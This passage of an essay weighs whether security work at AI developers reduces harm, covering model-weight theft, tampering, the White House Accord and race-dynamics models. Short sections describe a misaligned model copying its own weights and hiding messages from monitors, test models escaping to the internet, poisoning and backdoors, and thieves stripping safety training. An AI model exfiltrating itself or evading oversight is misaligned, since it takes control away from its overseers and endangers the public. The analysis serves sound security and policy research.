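*r* = *a* − *q* × *b*.

Suppose the applicant would cut the probability of theft by 0.10% of its value, the next candidate would cut it by 0.08%, and the company would fill the post nine times out of ten without the applicant. The applicant's real contribution is then 0.10% − 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.028%, a little over a quarter of the full 0.10%. If the company would fill the post only half the time, the contribution rises to 0.06%. But if the next candidate would achieve 0.12% and the company would fill the post nine times out of ten,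 the contribution is 0.10% − 0.9 × 0.12% = −0.008%, so hiring the applicant makes theft slightly more likely. Taking a security job can therefore do harm even without the side effects that *S* represents, because it can keep out someone more able.

The calculation leaves out what happens to the rejected candidate. If that person joins another developer's security team, the field as a whole gains someone. This is the better argument for entering a field that is short of people. It is strongest for an applicant who brings scarce skills from elsewhere, such as a cloud provider or an intelligence agency, and weak for someone who moves from one AI developer's security team to another's.

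#### How short of people is the field?

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that the number would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75. Their employer had been looking for one such expert since February 2018 without success. Senior people in the profession told them that good candidates could choose among jobs paying six or seven figures.

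One reader replied that finding security consultants, at $200 an hour or more, had been challenging only "within the normal limits of how challenging hiring always is". The employer answered that it wanted someone rarer than a technician, a person who could work out which states might attack a small organisation and design defences against them.

Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 forecast counted only people in roles aimed at catastrophic risk. Comparing it with Anthropic's security headcount makes it look far too low, because a team of a few dozen that was about to double would have come close to 75 on its own, and most of those people do ordinary security work. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, offers a closer comparison. It surveys five neglected problems, including protecting models from theft and tampering, verifying what rivals' computers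 are doing, and containing models that act against their owners. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have helped advance work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equal to 40 to 60 working full time. The full-time figure falls between the forecast's two thresholds, with three of its ten years left.

The two counts suggest that some security workers are much easier to replace than others. An employer can recruit from a large profession to manage logins and patch servers, but very few people understand both machine-learning systems and attacks by intelligence agencies, so a vacancy requiring both may stay open for a long time. Chaver thinks the greatest shortages are of mid-career engineers from AI developers, large cloud companies and national security, and of people who know AI hardware in depth. An applicant who fits either description has a low *q*. Job advertisements alone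 cannot establish how replaceable an applicant is, because they don't show how many people apply or how long posts stay empty.

#### Where commercial motives run out

A company pays for protection as long as the protection saves it money. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, and a $200 million project would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. The project would save the developer $50 million on average, which is less than the developer would spend on it. Counting everyone's losses, it would save $1.05 billion on average, more than five times its cost.

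Ladish thought commercial motives would lead most companies to reach SL3 and perhaps some to reach SL4, but none to reach SL5. His rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that did not, so he expected that governments would have to help with money and expertise.

Bloomfield gives a small example of how security professionals inherit their employers' priorities. When the technology company's security chief recommended cyber insurance, Bloomfield objected that it would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its own citizens. The chief remarked that nobody could sue the developer for that, then agreed. Bloomfield thought the chief was unused to considering anything beyond the company's own survival, not callous. Bloomfield adds that many companies and security professionals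 explicitly do not try to defend against states.

An unusually motivated recruit might be worth more than an equally skilled one with conventional aims. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested in 2019 that people worried about catastrophe would spend relatively more effort on defending against state attackers. That is reasonable, though nobody seems to have measured it. The recruit still has to do the work the company pays for, which may be securing customer logins rather than defending against states.

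This leads to a disagreement about where such people should work. Thiergart advised them to join developers' security teams if they could, because those teams will have to implement any new protection. Chaver agrees that these jobs are the most direct way to work on the problem, but notes that they concentrate on urgent, short-term tasks. Outside organisations can develop what developers will need later, and there are few of them. Private start-ups only partly fill the gap, because customers do not yet pay for anything close to SL5. The case for working outside developers seems stronger for measures that no developer would fund today, if some developer eventually adopts them.

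### What the White House Accord requires

If the government required every developer to build strong defences, the companies would have to hire, and any single applicant would matter less. The obvious candidate for such a requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI).

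*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that the two-page accord calls for. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

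The timetable came in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

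The four layers cover what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, but none mentions protecting weights from theft. The closest they come to a security requirement is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Meeting it will take security engineers, because containing a model uses many of the same tools as keeping intruders out: isolated networks, narrow permissions and constant monitoring. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so it could include weight security in them, but it could also meet the January deadline without hiring anyone to protect the weights.

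The accord may even draw people away from weight security for a while. Six companies have promised internal teams and auditors within weeks of each other, and the quickest way to staff a monitoring team is to move people who already understand the company's systems. If companies do that, weight-security jobs would be harder to fill, and each applicant would matter more.

The federal government also has an unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Fortune (2026) described reports that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed logs of all access and limits on which employees could use them. If the reports are accurate, developers that take part will need some of the protection RAND recommends, at least during each model's review. That would give them a reason to hire security staff whether or not they fear theft themselves. But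 the reports are a weak basis for predicting how much they will hire, because few people have read the framework itself.

### How a good engineer can achieve nothing

A new employee who fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty still has to do work that makes theft harder. Several ordinary things could prevent this.

One is that the employer wants proof of security more than security itself. Bloomfield describes a company with altruistic aims that hired contractors because it feared an attack could stop it from achieving its mission. The contractors wrote security policies, which help to show customers that a supplier meets recognised standards. These policies told staff, "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale", although the company had clearly explained its motives, which had nothing to do with sales. Bloomfield supposes that the contractors had heard other clients talk about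 a mission without meaning it.

Developers face a growing number of such demands from large customers, their own safety frameworks and now the accord. Audits can expose real weaknesses, but their value depends on who sets the test. Avani Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, asked who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO*, a 2026 article about the accord's "giant loophole". Her firm sells accredited audits of AI systems, so it stands to gain from a rule that only accredited auditors qualify, but the worry is sound. If a company writes the standard and also chooses and pays the auditor, the engineer who prepares for the audit may produce a lot of paperwork that adds little protection.

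Improving security can achieve little or nothing if the attacker has another way in. Suppose a thief could get the weights by bribing an employee for $2 million or by breaking into a supplier for $3 million. If an engineer makes bribery five times as expensive, it now costs $10 million, but the thief can go through the supplier instead, so the cost of the theft rises by only $1 million. If a colleague then secures the supplier to the same standard, the cost rises by another $7 million. Each engineer's contribution depends on the other's, and most of the value comes from closing the last easy route.

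Attackers do look for the easier route. Ladish recounted that China obtained designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and moving on from there. In 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$, many of them apparently teenagers, got into Nvidia mainly by tricking people, and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. The group also broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. AI developers share suppliers too. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the open internet during safety tests and compromised outside organisations. The Next Web (2026) noted that all three had used the same testing company. Those were failures to contain a model rather than thefts, but they show how one contractor's mistake can undo several developers' precautions.

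A recruit who can choose what to work on should therefore look for the easiest remaining route for an attacker. It may well be something dull, such as an old supplier account that nobody has closed or a release process with no second check. Fixing it could do more than a year of work on defenses that are already strong. Specialists often can't choose, since their managers hire them for one part of the system.

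Finally, managers can refuse what the security team proposes. Strong protection slows researchers down. They wait for approval to run experiments, lose tools they like and cannot export their results freely, so they ask for exceptions, each of which seems sensible on its own. A security engineer can describe the danger but seldom has the authority to make a research director accept a delay, especially when a competitor is about to release a better model. RAND warns that serious productivity losses begin at SL4, which suggests that these conflicts will become more frequent as developers try to move up the scale.

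The job can still be worthwhile after a refusal, because the engineer may win the next argument or have a design ready when a theft elsewhere frightens the board into paying for it. But if an employer grants every exception, even an excellent engineer's *r* is close to zero. Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask, for example, who may approve exceptions to the rules on access to weights and when the security team last stopped one.

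## What harm follows when a model is stolen or tampered with?

The advice to guard model weights even at a distrusted company assumes that theft would be bad in nearly every plausible scenario. Karnofsky gave a version of this premise in his 2023 Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*, arguing that cautious developers need time for safety work and that things look "a lot bleaker" if incautious people can steal a model from them and rush to use it. His argument assumes a careful victim and an incautious thief. An applicant who distrusts the employer needs a different argument, based on what thieves would do with the model, which varies greatly from one thief to another.

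### The safeguards a thief leaves behind

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block certain answers and close accounts. A thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere avoids all of these controls. The stolen model still has its safety training, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that a thief can remove it with relatively few extra training examples and keep the model's full abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the thief can use the model itself to write these examples instead of collecting them.

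Filtering hazardous material out of the training data works better than adding protection afterwards, because it leaves no hazardous knowledge in the model for a thief to unlock. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which filtered models were far harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models protected after training. A thief can still give a filtered model the missing documents, though.

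Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, know that strangers will modify their work and can prepare for it, but a developer that never meant to release its model may not have prepared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore warns that stolen closed models could pose the same risks as open ones "potentially without any of the mitigations". It adds that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate company.

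### Four kinds of thief

Anyone who steals a model's weights escapes the owner's safeguards, but to use the weights they need computers, people who can run the model, and a way to avoid getting caught.

| Thief | Computing power | Skilled staff | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Rented or hijacked servers, enough for a few copies | Needs engineers who can run a very large model | Must hide from cloud companies and police |
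| Small state | A modest stock of chips | Has hackers and scientists, but few AI specialists | Easy at home, harder when buying chips abroad |
| Rival company | Plenty | Plenty | Hard, since staff or the victim may recognise the model |
| Major power | Plenty | Plenty | Easy |

Stealing a model would probably help a criminal group least, because criminals can already use open-weight models that are nearly as good. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help with hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, came behind only two American models when Z.ai ran ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a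 known flaw into a complete working attack. The British and American governments' AI institutes also used ExploitBench in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A gang that stole a leading model might do better to sell it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines another country paying $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth so much while free models are only a few months behind. An ideologically motivated hacker might post the weights online. In their framework, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since running and modifying such models takes a lot of hardware and expertise. But they also note that one professional team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for everyone. Z.ai staff co-wrote the framework, and the company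 has an interest in making open release look manageable, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

A small state is in a similar position. TNW's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* describes a North Korean group running open models on its own hardware, where no AI company can monitor it. The account relies on one security firm, Genians, and nobody has independently verified it. Unlike a gang, a state may have laboratories, an army and a reason to keep a terrible weapon in reserve.

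The premise is weakest when the thief is a rival company. A rival has the chips and engineers to use a stolen model but can't easily sell access to it. Banerjee suggests that an owner could train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious product. The weights also reveal little about how the owner made the model beyond its architecture. If the owner trained it on internal documents, however, the thief could ask it for trade secrets. A rival with customers and a reputation would probably restore most of the safeguards. Much of the damage would then be the victim's lost income, which an applicant who distrusts the victim needn't count as a loss to the world.

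A major power could use a stolen model on a large scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. But if China stole a model that could do AI research by itself, he thought, it could begin automating its own research at once, and any American lead would vanish.

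### Can a small thief afford the worst uses?

In 2024 Trevor Levin wrote that nobody should be able to steal a model capable of greatly speeding up AI research. Oliver Habryka, an OpenAI critic who had made an exception for security jobs, was not convinced. He argued in part that a thief with fewer resources was "not that dangerous", because dangerous uses of a model would require hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to buy secretly. He added that he was "quite confused" about how much computing power those uses would need.

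Another participant strongly disagreed, arguing that someone who wants one weapon doesn't have to run the model for long: "You just need to extract the recipe." A weak state or a wealthy group could get the design with brief access to a little computing power.

The critic seems to be right about cost. RAND's 2024 figure was half a cent per thousand tokens, so ten million tokens (about 7.5 million words) would cost $50. A thief with no data centre might pay a hundred times as much, which is still only $5,000. Habryka's objection holds for uses that need many copies of the model running constantly, such as watching a whole population or training a more powerful successor.

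Evidence from hacking also favours the critic. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before their users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task with Firefox. The model built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Attackers have also begun to use such tools. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the company Dream had found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

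The evidence on biological weapons is much less direct. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on weights, considered biology one of the most plausible routes to harm on a global scale, but thought it unclear whether general AI models were yet a "game changer". Researchers have since retrained open-weight models specifically for biological misuse, to compare them with other open and closed models. Even if a stolen model scored highly on such a test, the thief would still have to obtain materials, make the agent, test it and spread it, and no researcher can ethically check how many people would succeed. Cheap computing removes one obstacle, though perhaps not the largest for a gang without a laboratory.

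Habryka also gave an answer that doesn't depend on cost. He regarded biological attacks as a vastly smaller problem than human extinction, and thought extinction would almost certainly come from an AI pursuing it without any human misuse. Killing everyone takes elaborate planning, and the people needed to carry out the plan don't want to die. He also expected AI systems to become that dangerous on the world's largest clusters years before leaked weights of the same systems did on a small cluster.

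The critic conceded that a terrorist group was unlikely to end civilisation in the roughly three years that might remain before human-level AI. But they suggested that a hostile AI might recruit such a group and give it the instructions it needed.

Habryka's argument is a good one about extinction, but it does less to show that theft by a small group would be tolerable. Causing a pandemic that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes ever committed, even if the species survived. Habryka also thought that lesser disasters might do some good by rallying people against building more powerful AI, though he was unsure about the further effects. If he is right, a few thefts would benefit the world. But a frightened government might equally respond by building more powerful AI of its own, so this is a weak reason to discount the victims.

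### What theft adds when similar models are free

If anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model, the thief gains only a head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, and the British institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

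Let *N* be the number of months between a theft and the release of a public equivalent. Suppose a gang that has such a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a disaster. The theft makes the danger begin now instead of in month *N*, when the gang would have downloaded the public model. If *N* is four, the theft adds about four percentage points to the chance of a disaster, or about one if the gang needs three months to get the stolen model running. In general, theft brings the danger forward by at most *N* months.

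This matters for the applicant because the side effects of security work don't shrink when the harm from theft does. In the earlier invented example, a theft would do 1,000 units of harm and the job was worth 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. If a public equivalent is coming soon and the theft would do only 300 units of extra harm, the job is worth 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05.

There are several reasons to think that *N* is often larger than the published lags. One is that those lags are counted from the closed model's release, and a thief may get the model before then. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which it said had found exploitable flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". According to 80,000 Hours, a small group of partners used the delay to repair critical systems, and a public version appeared eight weeks later. The US government forced Anthropic to disable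 it within days. Someone who had stolen Mythos in April would have had it for two months before the release and perhaps six or seven more before an open model caught up. The early months would also have been the most dangerous, because the partners had not finished their repairs. Open models arrive after defenders have had time to prepare, so judging theft by experience with them could lead people to underestimate the danger.

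*N* also depends on somebody publishing an equivalent model. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, and Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses certain thresholds. If open-weight developers follow that advice, or governments require them to, the most dangerous abilities might stay private for years. Weight security would then be worth much more than it is today.

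Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once newer ones surpass it. Nevo thought it might for economic competition, but said that someone who wants to do something terrible needs only a model that is good enough for that purpose. A short head start limits how long the extra danger lasts, but it doesn't limit the size of a disaster that happens during that time.

#### Why steal what you can distil?

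A rival that can distil a model may not need its weights. US security agencies named six Chinese firms they believe distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to abilities extracted from American models. Both accounts come from the American side of the rivalry, and it is hard to know how far the Chinese firms would have got without distillation.

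If the accusations are broadly right, distillation is one reason why *N* is short. Guarding the weights does nothing to lengthen *N*, but detecting networks of fake accounts might. The two kinds of work complement each other, because stopping distillation would make the weights more tempting to steal. Unlike theft, distillation works only on a model that the copier can query, so it can't copy one that the developer keeps internal.

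#### The exception for models that speed up research

Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that accelerates AI research, such as one that makes research five times as fast. Suppose a thief gets that model four months before a public equivalent appears. In that time the thief makes 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace, which puts it 16 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The thief keeps that extra progress after the equivalent comes out, so the harm in this case can last much longer than *N*.

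Such a thief needs a lot of computing power, so Habryka's objection applies in full. In one of Levin's examples, a thief with a fifth of the owner's computing power takes 20 months to finish a step that the owner could finish in four. A gang would gain almost nothing from the speed-up, though a major power might gain a great deal.

The case for security jobs is complicated by the fact that the most harmful theft is likely to be by a leading state, the kind of attacker developers are furthest from being able to stop. An engineer who helps to raise a company from SL2 to SL3 mostly shuts out thieves who can already download something nearly as good. That work still has value when a developer's model is well ahead of anything downloadable, as with Mythos, and SL5 has to be built on top of it. But multiplying the harm of the worst theft by the chance of stopping an ordinary thief gives a meaningless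 figure that overstates the value of the work.

### When someone alters the model

Stealing a model leaves the owner's copy unchanged, so the owner's customers may never notice, but tampering harms them directly. 80,000 Hours gives two examples. Someone who altered a model that writes code could put a backdoor, a hidden way in, on millions of machines, and someone who altered a model an army uses to plan attacks might redirect a missile. It adds that poisoned training data can make a model fail on inputs the attacker chooses or learn false information.

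The attack on SolarWinds, whose programs businesses and governments use to manage their networks, shows how far the harm from tampering with a model could spread. In an operation that began in 2019, hackers whom experts link to Russian intelligence got into the system that assembles the company's software. They swapped malicious files into the version customers received, while the code that SolarWinds' programmers saw stayed clean. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor. The hackers then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including the US Treasury and NATO, and went unnoticed for about 14 months.

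A developer whose coding assistant is used at thousands of companies is as attractive a target as SolarWinds was, and an attack on it would be harder to investigate. Once investigators of the SolarWinds attack knew what to look for, they could search other networks for the same malicious files. An altered model may contain no such file, only slight changes to some of its many numbers, which nobody can interpret.

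The argument about *N* months doesn't make tampering less worrying, because a clean model elsewhere doesn't protect people who are using the altered one. The employer's character also matters less than it does for theft. Bloomfield points out that hacks often hurt outsiders who trusted the company, and this applies to a reckless AI developer's customers too. For an applicant who distrusts the employer, preventing tampering is a better reason to take the job than preventing theft.

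How much good one employee would do is harder to estimate. The reason to expect that someone will tamper with a leading model is largely that attacks like the one on SolarWinds have happened, and no one can yet reliably detect expertly poisoned data. But a developer that finds a problem in a model it runs on its own servers can replace the model for every customer at once, while a flaw in an open-weight model persists wherever someone doesn't install the corrected version.

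### When the model copies itself

Banerjee's list of possible thieves includes the model itself. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might copy its weights to computers where nobody is monitoring it. Several defences against human thieves would also hinder the model. A cap on outgoing traffic slows the transfer whoever starts it, and narrow permissions limit what both programs and employees can reach.

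The model would still be an unusual insider. 80,000 Hours warns that it might have wider access than any single employee, act across many systems before staff could respond, and hide messages in innocent-looking text. A security team that plans only for dishonest colleagues may miss all of this.

An escaped copy would need its own computers, so the objection about computing power applies here too. On a few rented servers, it could do far less than the original does in a data centre, unless it found a way to get more computing power. But this theft can happen without anyone wanting it. The developer gains nothing from it, so even a company that cares only about its own business has a reason to let its security staff prevent it.

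## Do secure developers race harder or gain time for caution?

Theft makes coming first less valuable, which opponents of racing might welcome. Peter Jordan used this point to argue against security work in *Hot Take*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum.

Jordan starts from two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring neither profit nor military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay to build human-level AI. If nobody could ever steal a model, the first company or country to build such a system could dominate everyone else, so every contender would have an enormous incentive to invest and hurry. The real world lies in between, because states can almost certainly steal from any leading developer while most private individuals can't. Jordan argues that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive because it leaves fewer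 possible thieves.

Security also makes losing worse. When it is weak, a developer that comes second can still hope to copy the winner's model. In an invented example, having the only copy of a powerful model is worth 100 units, and having one of two copies is worth 30. Let *t* be the probability that the loser steals the winner's model. The winner can expect 100 × (1 − *t*) + 30 × *t*, and the loser can expect 30 × *t*. The difference between them is the reason to race:

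100 × (1 − *t*).

If theft has an 80% chance of succeeding, winning is worth only 20 units more than losing. If better security cuts that chance to 20%, the difference is 80 units, so both sides have four times as much reason to hurry.

A single employee who reduces *t* by a thousandth of its value, from 80% to 79.92%, raises the difference from 20 to 20.08, so this is one of the side effects that shrink with the employee's contribution to security. The effect also depends on what people believe, since a rival that doesn't know the company's defences have improved has no new reason to fear losing.

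### Why do investors pay for models that thieves could take?

Jordan noticed that the argument seems to imply that hardly anyone should have been investing in human-level AI when security was so weak. Yet OpenAI was raising $40 billion with the explicit goal of building it. Jordan was confused by this and asked readers for an explanation.

Investors may not expect anyone to steal the weights, since there is no confirmed case. Theft might also cost a developer far less than its full value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that serving customers gives a company data that competitors can't buy or easily reproduce. A thief doesn't get the victim's customers or data centres either, and a rival company would have trouble selling a stolen model openly.

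If investors already expect to profit despite weak security, better security may not make them invest much more. Jordan's argument is more convincing when applied to governments. A company can still sell its services after a foreign army copies its model, but a government that wanted a military advantage over that army loses that advantage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) helps show how much this could matter. It models two countries that can each race or accept a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 85%.

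Suppose the countries are evenly matched, a country that races alone wins 82% of the time, and only the winner's safety matters. If *W* is 0.5, mutual restraint gives each country 0.75, while racing alone gives 0.79, so both are tempted to race. If theft reduces *W* to 0.3, mutual restraint gives 0.85 and racing alone gives 0.82, so neither gains by racing alone. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too (0.72) than by holding back (0.67). In this example, the threat of theft makes restraint possible but not certain.

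*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise cites the risk of theft as one reason to doubt that racing would secure a decisive lead. It concedes that developers might remove this obstacle by improving their cybersecurity, perhaps with AI's help.

### What a lead buys

The usual reply to Jordan is that a developer with a secure lead can stop to check its work. Both ideas fit into the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

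A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Doing so would give the second team a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s* × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when

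*s* = Δ / *e*.

This is the safest the leader can be without prompting the second team to gamble on overtaking it. A leader that is ahead by at least *e* can choose complete safety.

Better security can raise Δ by stopping the follower from catching up through theft. It can also raise *e*, because a loser who can't copy the winner's AI has more to fear. The table gives three invented cases.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (Δ / *e*) |
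|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, so the follower stays close by stealing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Strong security, leader well ahead | 0.6 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Strong security, rivals close anyway | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% |

So the same improvement in security can make a clear leader more careful but two closely matched rivals more reckless. An applicant who accepts the model should expect the effect to depend on how rivals keep up with the employer. If they rely on stealing its work, better security lengthens the employer's lead, but if they rely on their own research, it mostly increases what each developer stands to gain or lose from the race.

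Theft can also add a competitor. In this model, extra teams make a disaster more likely unless each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a larger share of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed when the pool is divided among more developers. A thief may also be more willing to deploy a dangerous system once it has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between great powers, a country that is behind often leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up with the leader.

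Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader uses all of its spare lead to improve safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company could instead use that time to sell more or get further ahead.

### Levin's example, with the arithmetic corrected

In 2024, Trevor Levin illustrated the value of a secure lead with a hypothetical company or country, X, whose model can automate 90% of AI research. Working at full speed, X needs about four months to build the next model and four more to build a superintelligent one. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months even if it had X's current model. If Y can't steal that model, it first needs about 18 months to build an equivalent.

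Neither side is sure of these figures, though each knows its own pace better than its rival's. Levin gave 80% ranges, meaning each side sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure falls outside them.

| Time needed for one step | X's range | Y's range |
|---|---|---|
| By X | 2–8 months | 1–16 months |
| By Y, with the stolen model | 5–80 months | 10–40 months |

Levin concluded that X, planning for a fast rival, would have five months after a theft before Y reached superintelligence. Without the theft, Y would first need at least 12 months to build its own equivalent, so X would have 17 months. But five months is X's low estimate for one step, and Y has to complete two. If each step takes Y five months, X has 10 months after a theft and 22 without one.

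X still loses 12 months to the theft, which was Levin's main point, but the correction makes its position afterward less desperate. X needs eight months if its work goes as expected, so it could lose with a five-month lead but would finish two months ahead with a 10-month lead. Levin also thought both sides would see a victory for Y as "easily possible". If we treat the ranges as bell curves on a logarithmic scale and assume the two sides' paces vary independently, each side would give Y about a 9% chance of winning.

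That may be enough to frighten X if it dreads losing. Suppose X wants to spend half its computing power on safety, which would stretch its two steps from eight months to 16. It could still beat a fast rival if nobody had stolen its model, because it would have 22 months, but after a theft it would have only 10.

On the central estimates, however, Y would need 40 months after the theft, so X could work at half speed and still finish two years ahead. X feels rushed because it doesn't know how slow Y is. Preventing the theft would raise the time X can count on from 10 months to 22. Learning Y's true pace would raise it to 40, even if the theft had happened.

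The example also assumes that a fifth of the computing power means a fifth of the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a treaty to pause AI development, assumes instead that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. Y would then need about nine months per step, or 18 months in total, compared with X's eight. This makes theft considerably more dangerous, because a thief with little hardware would be less far behind.

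### Would rivals calm down if they could see each other's models?

Levin gave his example in reply to Oliver Habryka, who had argued that hardening models against theft might make a race worse because rivals couldn't check what the other side had. Habryka compared this to a nuclear arms race in which two equally matched rivals each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each spends more to guard against it, then sees the other's spending and adds more of its own. If they could count each other's warheads, both might stop.

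Habryka guessed, though not confidently, that the best arrangement would let major nations access each other's models. He also agreed with Jordan that developers have less reason to race if others can quickly copy what they build, but he thought this mattered less than verification.

There are historical cases on both sides. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the race to build long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than a thousand.

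In the space race, by contrast, accurate information made the Americans race harder. Before October 1957 the American government underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave its own a low priority. Then the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the Americans launched their first satellite four months later.

The 2013 race model also gives mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

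| What each team knows | Capability matters a lot, high enmity | Capability matters little, moderate enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

(In the first case capabilities range from 0 to 2 and *e* is 1. In the second they range from 0 to 0.5 and *e* is 0.5.)

Teams that can see each other's progress are more dangerous in the first case and less dangerous in the second. This information makes a race safer when it shows that one side is far behind and might as well be careful, but more dangerous when it shows that the two are close enough for either to win by skipping a few precautions.

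Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but no longer certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much a higher score improves a team's chances. When decisiveness is low, a slightly better score hardly helps, so teams have little reason to sacrifice safety for it. They found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities reduces the risk unless decisiveness is high, which they expect late in a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done. In the early years of nuclear research, for example, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results, and the American project became secretive and hurried only once a bomb looked achievable.

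If AI development follows the same course, Habryka's argument is strongest early on and weakest near the end, when a stolen model would be most valuable.

#### Inspecting a model without taking it

Levin pointed out that stealing a rival's model gives you the model, whereas counting its warheads gives you only information. A model can also help to build its successor, while warheads help little in making more warheads. Habryka accepted this as an important argument against letting models spread. He still thought the comparison might hold, because he expected computing power, which a thief can't copy, to matter more than model weights.

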